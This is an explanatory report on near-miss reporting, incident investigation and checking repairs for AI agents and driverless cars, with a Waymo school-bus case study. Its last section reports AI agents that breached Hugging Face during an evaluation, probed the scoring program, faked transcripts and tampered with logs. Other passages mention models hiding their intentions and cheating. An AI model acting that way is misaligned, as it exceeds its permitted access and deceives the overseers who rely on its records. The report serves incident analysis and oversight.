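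California required companies testing driverless cars on its roads to report their disengagements and mileage each year, and journalists often used the figures to rank the companies. The counts were a poor measure of safety, partly because nervous or inattentive safety drivers affect when takeovers happen, and partly because a harmless takeover counted the same as one that prevented a death. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. The first has 100 takeovers, one of which prevented a collision, and the second has ten, five of which prevented collisions. The second company has a tenth as many disengagements, but without the takeovers its software would have caused five times as many collisions.

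Companies also drove on different roads and decided for themselves which takeovers to report. A company could improve its figures by choosing easier routes. It could also improve them by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous.

### Small events and large ones

In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published an estimate that for each major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers still quote this ratio. Many readers took it as a general law and concluded that reducing minor events would reduce major ones in proportion.

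Heinrich's ratio doesn't hold generally. In the US road figures that Kalra and Paddock used, there are about 71 reported injuries for every death. Heinrich used different categories, so this is not a direct test, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio in driving, factory work and medicine. A ratio can also change when someone acts on it by preventing minor injuries. If a warehouse gives its staff gloves, minor cuts may fall by half while deaths from forklift trucks stay the same. In a chat assistant, frequent mistakes about dates and rare encouragement of self-harm probably have different causes, so fixing the dates would not be evidence that the assistant encourages self-harm less often.

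The best reply to the objection to a fixed ratio is to sort near misses by how they could lead to harm and estimate a separate chance of harm for each kind, as the nuclear programme does. A car's late detection of a cyclist is then evidence about collisions with cyclists and need not be treated as evidence about battery fires. However, some accidents may have no recorded near misses, because the first failure of that kind causes harm at once or because nobody recognises the warning. The sum of the estimates for known kinds can therefore be too low, and for the unknown kinds the assessor still has only the 3/*n* bound.

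### Reading a near miss as proof of safety

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer. In one of their experiments, all participants received data about failures, and those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses were more willing to take the risky option. The experiments used imagined space missions, so they can't show how large the effect is among working engineers.

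Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then (a different Heinrich) cite field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck later let their insurance lapse. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how US airlines, which watch near misses closely, responded to them. According to The Daily Universe's summary, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved their safety after accidents, including those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious.

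It isn't always irrational to find a harmless outcome reassuring. Suppose an engineer considers it equally likely that a certain fault ends in harm 2% of the time or 20% of the time. After one harmless fault, the probability of the lower figure should rise from 50% to 55%:

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.55

That is a small change. If the engineer had thought the fault almost impossible, its occurrence should raise the estimated accident rate by much more than the harmless outcome lowers it.

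How people describe a near miss also affects the risks they take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks when they see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and fewer when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace-health specialists, explains that the same event can look "resilient", because good work prevented the accident, or "vulnerable", because luck did. A report form could therefore ask what prevented the harm and whether that would work again.

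BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research in which NASA recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's importance. This supports the view that organisations can correct the bias, although an organisation that recognises more near misses does not necessarily have fewer accidents.

### How aviation gets people to report

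In 1974 an airliner crashed on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an air traffic controller. Investigators learned that another airline had earlier had a similar near miss there but had warned only its own pilots. Two years later the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

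Three features encourage people to report their own mistakes:

- **Confidentiality.** Staff may call the reporter with questions, but they then return the part of the form with the person's name and remove identifying details from the report.
- **Limited immunity.** The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, will not penalise a reporter for an accidental violation that did not cause an accident. A person can use this protection only once in five years.
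- **A neutral operator.** NASA runs the system and has no power to punish anyone. It doesn't pass individual reports to the FAA for enforcement.

NASA sends alerts to airlines, manufacturers and controllers about serious hazards, and puts the anonymous reports in a public database.

The system's counts can show that a problem is common. From 1988 to 1994 it received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. NASA concludes that at least that many overshoots happened, and probably many more. That minimum may be enough to justify action, but like other counts of voluntary reports, it can't provide a rate per flight or a reliable trend.

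### What would count for AI

Proposals to report AI failures often draw on such systems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI after release, and suggests that existing regulators could act on many of the risks this reporting uncovers. GovAI's proposal goes further and would make developers report near misses.

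The definition needs care. In a passage that Georgetown University McDonough School of Business quotes, the International Civil Aviation Organization includes any occurrence, other than an accident, that "affected or could have affected the safety of operation". Applied to a popular chat assistant, similar wording could cover millions of wrong answers. A more useful definition would require a specific harm and name the safeguard that prevented it:

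| System | Possible near miss | What prevented harm | Who could report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | It recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | The user reads the label | The user, or the developer if the user mentions it |
| Diagnostic tool | It marks a scan with a tumour as clear | A radiologist sees the tumour | The radiologist or hospital |
| Agent | It tries to delete a customer database without permission | An access control blocks the command | The developer or the company using the agent |

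Near misses are hardest to identify with chat assistants. A developer can find dangerous advice in its logs but usually can't tell whether the user followed it, so what looks like a near miss may have been an accident.

The number of recorded near misses can be misleading when it depends on people catching a diagnostic tool's errors. Suppose a tool misses 100 tumours a year and radiologists catch 90 of them, recording 90 near misses and leaving ten patients undiagnosed. If the radiologists come to trust the tool and catch only 70, recorded near misses fall by 22% while the number of undiagnosed patients triples. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how this could happen. When a system works smoothly in everyday use, people's reliance on it can grow faster than its performance justifies, and severe failures may be too rare to correct that overreliance.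 The paper offers this as a framework, not as a measurement. A hospital could check for undetected tumours by having specialists reread a random sample of scans that both the tool and the radiologist had marked as clear.

Agents are the most promising case for a precursor calculation, because software can log every blocked action and engineers can test the block separately. Suppose an agent attempts 50 forbidden deletions per million tasks, and the access control lets one in 500 such commands through when engineers test it on a copy of the system. The estimated rate is 50 / 500, or 0.1 unauthorised deletions per million tasks. This assumes that the agent stops after a refusal. If it tries another route, such as a different tool or a password left in a file, testing single commands will understate the risk. Engineers would have to let the agent continue in the copy and count how often it eventually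 succeeds.

### Reporting schemes in 2026

Several existing schemes accept AI near misses, but none works quite like the aviation system. ECRI's confidential channel for health care is the closest, because its operator isn't a regulator. But ECRI is a private organisation, so it can't promise that a regulator will waive a penalty. The AI Incident Database depends mainly on journalists, who rarely hear about an error that a nurse or an access control stopped. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme that lets organisations share anonymised reports of AI incidents. It grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI systems, so it is less suited to ordinary mistakes.

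Immunity would also have to work differently for AI. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove much of that fear. An engineer at an AI company may instead fear being fired or sued for revealing confidential information. The company may fear lawsuits from customers, which a regulator usually can't block. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, which would cover some of these people. A developer that files reports from its own logs needs a different incentive, because it can choose what to log and where to set the threshold for reporting. The nuclear industry's compulsory reports and resident inspectors may be a better model there than aviation's voluntary reporting.

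## Finding the cause of an incident and checking the repair

A report of an incident or near miss shows that a system failed, but seldom why. A developer who repairs the wrong thing will probably see the failure again. Getting from an event to a lesson takes six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence, including the logs and a copy of the exact software version.
2. Reconstruct what happened, in order.
3. Find the factors that contributed.
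4. Repair the system, or change how people use it.
5. Turn the incident into a test and run it on every later version.
6. Check in real use that the failure has become rare enough.

Investigators may have little time to collect records, because companies delete them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing. If a company discovers in March that an agent sent wrong invoices in January, the logs may already have been deleted.

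Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if someone needs to investigate. They suggest longer periods for agents that do risky work, such as making purchases. Developers should also keep a log of every change to the training data, training methods and scaffolding. Without it, an investigator can't easily tell whether a recent update introduced the fault.

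### Waymo and school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its folding stop sign is out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to pupils getting off. The road-safety regulator NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents very likely because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

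By late November, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited them in an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), and asked whether the company had a fix and planned a recall. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

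Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, published by NHTSA in 2025. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Together, the feature and the new release sometimes caused a car waiting for a school bus to calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while examining a rise in violations, and installed a fix gradually between 5 and 17 November.

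Austin's school district complained that five of Waymo's 19 violations there came after a 5 November letter in which the company said updates were in place, Government Technology reported. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, but that can't explain later cases. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after 17 November. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when pupils get on and off buses. A district spokesperson said the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

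In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for video of each incident, the software version, the cause and the role of the remote workers who advise the cars. It also asked for the exposure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for the software of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. The company reported no collisions and linked the fault to 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November. It told a Texas broadcaster that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers" around school buses (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025)).

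Evidence already suggested that the recalled fault didn't account for every violation. The Austin district counted 20 citations by 1 December, so there were at least eight that Waymo had not traced to this fault, and these may have had another cause. The August release also can't have caused any Atlanta case that happened before it.

On 12 January 2026 another car passed a bus in Austin for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car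 passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody crashed. Two days later Austin reported another violation, involving a bus on a route for pupils with special needs.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential and has not concluded that the fix failed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits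 Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

### Three ways to analyse the January incident

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, so any analysis for now can only suggest factors to investigate. The simplest explanation is that a remote worker made a mistake, but even if that is true, it doesn't explain why one mistake was enough to send a car past a loading bus.

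Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and contextual factors from the task and surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The word "cognitive" doesn't imply a human-like mind, because the category covers only flaws visible in the agent's output and behaviour. The framework is for agents built on language models, but much of it can also apply to a car:

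| Group | Typical factors in an agent | Possible factor in the January incident | Records that an agent's investigators need |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data, user feedback, training method, standing instructions, scaffolding | The software let one answer release the car | Standing instructions, documentation, change log, logs from each component |
| Contextual | Unclear request, broken tool, missing or misleading information | The remote worker gave a wrong answer | User's request, pages and files the agent read, tool versions, permissions and errors |
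| Cognitive | Overlooked input, misunderstanding, bad choice, badly executed action | The car did not establish for itself that the signals were active | Written reasoning, replies and actions |

Timestamped records of reasoning and actions help with all three groups. The people who could make a repair differ between the groups. For example, Waymo's engineers could change the software, and its operations staff could retrain the remote workers.

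Outsiders usually can't complete such an analysis. Ezell and colleagues tried it on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could have exposed confidential data. They could list likely factors in each group from public information, but couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise a malicious instruction or had recognised it and complied anyway. Those two failures might need different repairs.

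A fault tree works backwards from the unwanted outcome, whereas the event trees of nuclear analysts work forwards from an initial problem. The analyst asks which combinations of failures could produce the outcome. A small tree for school buses might have two branches. A car passes a loading bus if

- it wrongly calculates that it is blocking the bus, or
- it asks a remote worker for help and the worker wrongly answers that the signals are off.

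The analyst then assigns a probability to each branch. Suppose that the November fix reduced the first branch to zero, that cars ask for help in 2% of encounters and that workers answer wrongly 1% of the time. The cars would still pass a bus once in 5,000 encounters. If they mostly ask when low sun spoils the camera's view, the worker sees the same poor picture and may be wrong 10% of the time, which gives one violation in 500 encounters. A perfect repair of one branch can therefore leave a serious risk, and its size depends on whether the two failures are linked.

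Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control and not only as chains of broken parts. In her method, called CAST, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. The analyst then asks why each decision seemed right at the time. In the January case the remote worker controlled the car, Waymo's managers set the worker's procedures, and regulators and the school district tried to influence the managers. An investigator would want to know:

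- what the worker could see, and for how long
- whether workers had heard about the earlier violations
- why the car needed no second check before moving
- how quickly the district's videos reached Waymo's engineers

Leveson's method could show that the software and the worker both followed their instructions and that the instructions were unsafe. A fault tree might miss that, because it includes only the failures that someone thought of. But Leveson's method gives no failure rate, and it requires interviews and company documents that outsiders seldom get. An assessor who wants a prediction could use her method to look for branches missing from the fault tree, then measure how often each of those failures occurs.

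### Testing a suspected cause

An agent's written reasoning can suggest the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent wrote out its plan to cheat before cheating. But they warn that the reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and they cite evidence that a model can learn to hide its intentions if training penalises it for writing about them.

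Asking the model afterwards why it acted as it did is even less reliable, because it can produce a plausible explanation from the transcript alone, and could do the same for a transcript written by another model. If an agent says it deleted a file because the instructions were ambiguous, that explanation is a hypothesis that needs testing.

An investigator can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the task again, but a single rerun proves little because models behave differently from run to run. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file in 20% of runs, and the investigator suspects an ambiguous instruction. If the investigator rewrites the instruction and repeats the task once, the file has an 80% chance of surviving even if the rewrite made no difference. Twenty runs in a row without a deletion would be good evidence that the rewrite helped, because they would happen only about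 1% of the time if it had no effect.

A careful investigator also reruns the original version and tests an unrelated change of about the same length, because any change to the instructions might alter the agent's behaviour. The replay must also reproduce the real conditions. OpenAI's replays of past conversations sometimes gave very inaccurate failure rates because they ran on different software from the live service.

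Even a well-designed experiment may not find a single root cause. According to Waymo, the fault behind the recall required both the old feature for priority vehicles and the new prediction method. Removing either would presumably have prevented the fault, so an engineer who tested only one would have called that the cause. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o seems to have been similar, because OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. When any of several fixes would prevent a failure, the developer can choose the one with the fewest side effects.

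### Why a regression test can pass while similar cases fail

A regression test checks whether an old fault has come back. Developers recreate the incident and run it on each new version. This is well worth doing for a machine-learning system, because retraining can change its response to any input. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the system will handle a similar case it has never encountered.

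Suppose Waymo's engineers had built a test from the fault behind the recall, in which a car waiting for a school bus wrongly calculates that it is in the way. The repaired software could pass this test every time, but the car in the January incident would still have driven past the bus, because a remote worker's wrong answer allowed it to proceed. A test of the software alone can't reveal a remote worker's error.

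The pass rate on old incidents is also a poor estimate of reliability because engineers keep working until the tests pass. If they turn all 19 Austin violations into tests, the car is almost guaranteed to pass every one eventually. Even if the 19 had been a random sample of encounters, passing them all would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 15%.

Retraining can make a repair harder to check, because the developer may add recordings of the incidents to the training data and then test on the same recordings. The model may then pass because it has learned the details of one junction in Austin, without learning to wait for buses. The developer can guard against this by training on, say, 13 of the 19 incidents and testing on the other six.

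Testers can also vary the circumstances of each incident. Four directions of approach, three road layouts, three kinds of light and two possible answers from the remote worker give 72 combinations, and the recorded incidents probably cover only a few of them. If the system passes all 72, it is less likely that the repair works only in the exact circumstances of the old incidents. The result still doesn't give a failure rate, because some combinations are much more common than others in use.

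The people in the system need testing too. A company could mix recordings of bus encounters with known answers into its remote workers' ordinary questions. If the workers answer ten out of 1,000 wrongly, the company has a measured estimate for that branch of the fault tree. It could then try a clearer question or a longer video and see whether the error rate falls.

### How much clean use a repair needs

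Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its repaired cars pass a loading bus in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. By the rule of three, it needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation. If one violation occurs, it needs about 47,000, and if two occur, about 63,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each encounter one such bus a week would need ten weeks of term to reach 30,000.

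Showing that a repair helped at all takes less evidence. If the cars had gone wrong once in every 500 encounters before the repair, 1,500 clean encounters afterwards would be good evidence of an improvement, but not that the problem is nearly gone.

The company also has to observe every encounter. Waymo's statement about citations is weaker evidence than a count of clean encounters, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or witness records it and an authority acts. If one violation in ten led to a citation, 30,000 encounters without a citation would support an upper limit of only one violation in 1,000 encounters. Schools close for the summer, so few school buses were running for part of the period since March. Waymo's generally good crash record is also weak evidence here, because stopped school buses are a very small part of its driving.

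NHTSA's statement has a similar weakness. The fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the failure rate stayed the same or rose, because the period after the fix was probably much longer. Suppose there were 20 violations in the two months before a repair and 30 in the seven school months after it. Then 60% of the violations came after the repair, although the monthly number fell by 57%. Publicity may also have led schools to look harder for violations. The later incidents do show that the November update did not stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses. To find out how much the update helped, NHTSA needs the number of encounters it asked for in December 2025, for the periods before and after the fix.

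Small counts can mislead in a before-and-after comparison. Suppose violations fall from 12 to five over the same number of encounters. If the repair had no effect, a fall at least that large would still happen about 7% of the time. Companies also tend to make repairs after an unusually bad period, so some of the fall would have happened without the repair.

A repair can also cause new failures. If engineers make a car much less likely to move near large vehicles, it may start to block ambulances. So the company has to count those failures too, even before anyone complains about them.

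While the evidence is incomplete, a company can limit the harm by using the system less. In 2026, after problems around construction zones on motorways, Waymo restricted motorway driving until it could find and address the root causes, according to the recall report (NHTSA, 2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to motorways on 25 June. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction, to keep the cars off the road for about eight hours each school day.

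### The Hugging Face investigations

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard it is to reconstruct an incident when different organisations hold the evidence. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets, detected and contained the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it did not know whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that, five days later, OpenAI identified the source as its own models, which had been undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation.

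Each group of investigators could see a different part of the event:

| Investigators | Evidence | What they examined |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Records from its own systems | What the intruder did there |
| OpenAI | Agents' transcripts and records of its evaluation systems | The breach and earlier activity by its agents |
| METR and Redwood Research | Access to OpenAI's evidence on its premises | The agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from 7 to 13 July |

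Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. That was enough to work out what the intruder had done, but the records didn't show which model was acting or what task it had. OpenAI had that information. Working with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, it concluded that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. In July it had described the source less precisely, as a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model.

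The explanation of what the agents were trying to do also changed. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to their evaluation in Hugging Face's datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood, an AI safety research group, then spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. This matters for the repair because better protection for the answers would not stop an agent that was trying to learn about the scoring.

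The investigators could not simply trust the transcripts. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed", or faked. Redwood's researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI*, that agents tried to tamper with logs. An investigator can compare a transcript with records that the agent couldn't alter, such as those of the organisation it attacked. Developers can make this comparison easier by sending a copy of each log entry to a system that no agent can write to.

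OpenAI's technical report describes earlier trouble with the agents, which communicated unexpectedly with each other in May and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. An analyst following Leveson would ask who saw those warnings, how they interpreted them and who had the authority to stop the evaluation. METR and Redwood concentrated on the week that OpenAI had defined as the incident, so the public has only OpenAI's own account of most of the earlier events.

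OpenAI's control over access to evidence also limited how independent the outside investigators could be. The report's opening, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, offers some reassurance by stating that, apart from redactions marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI updated its description of the incident to include limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later described some other incidents as separate. The article argues that dated corrections like these are a sign of honest reporting, and that silent changes would be the real failure. Dated corrections also help later researchers avoid counting one incident twice or repeating a cause that the investigators have since rejected.

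The investigations did not establish why the models were inclined to behave this way, and six days with the transcripts could not settle the question. According to The Decoder, METR had already called for companies to investigate how such motives arise from training and from the conditions of use, preferably with independent researchers. To test whether a particular part of training was responsible, OpenAI would have to train comparable models with and without it, run each many times in the same isolated environment, and count how often each one broke the rules.
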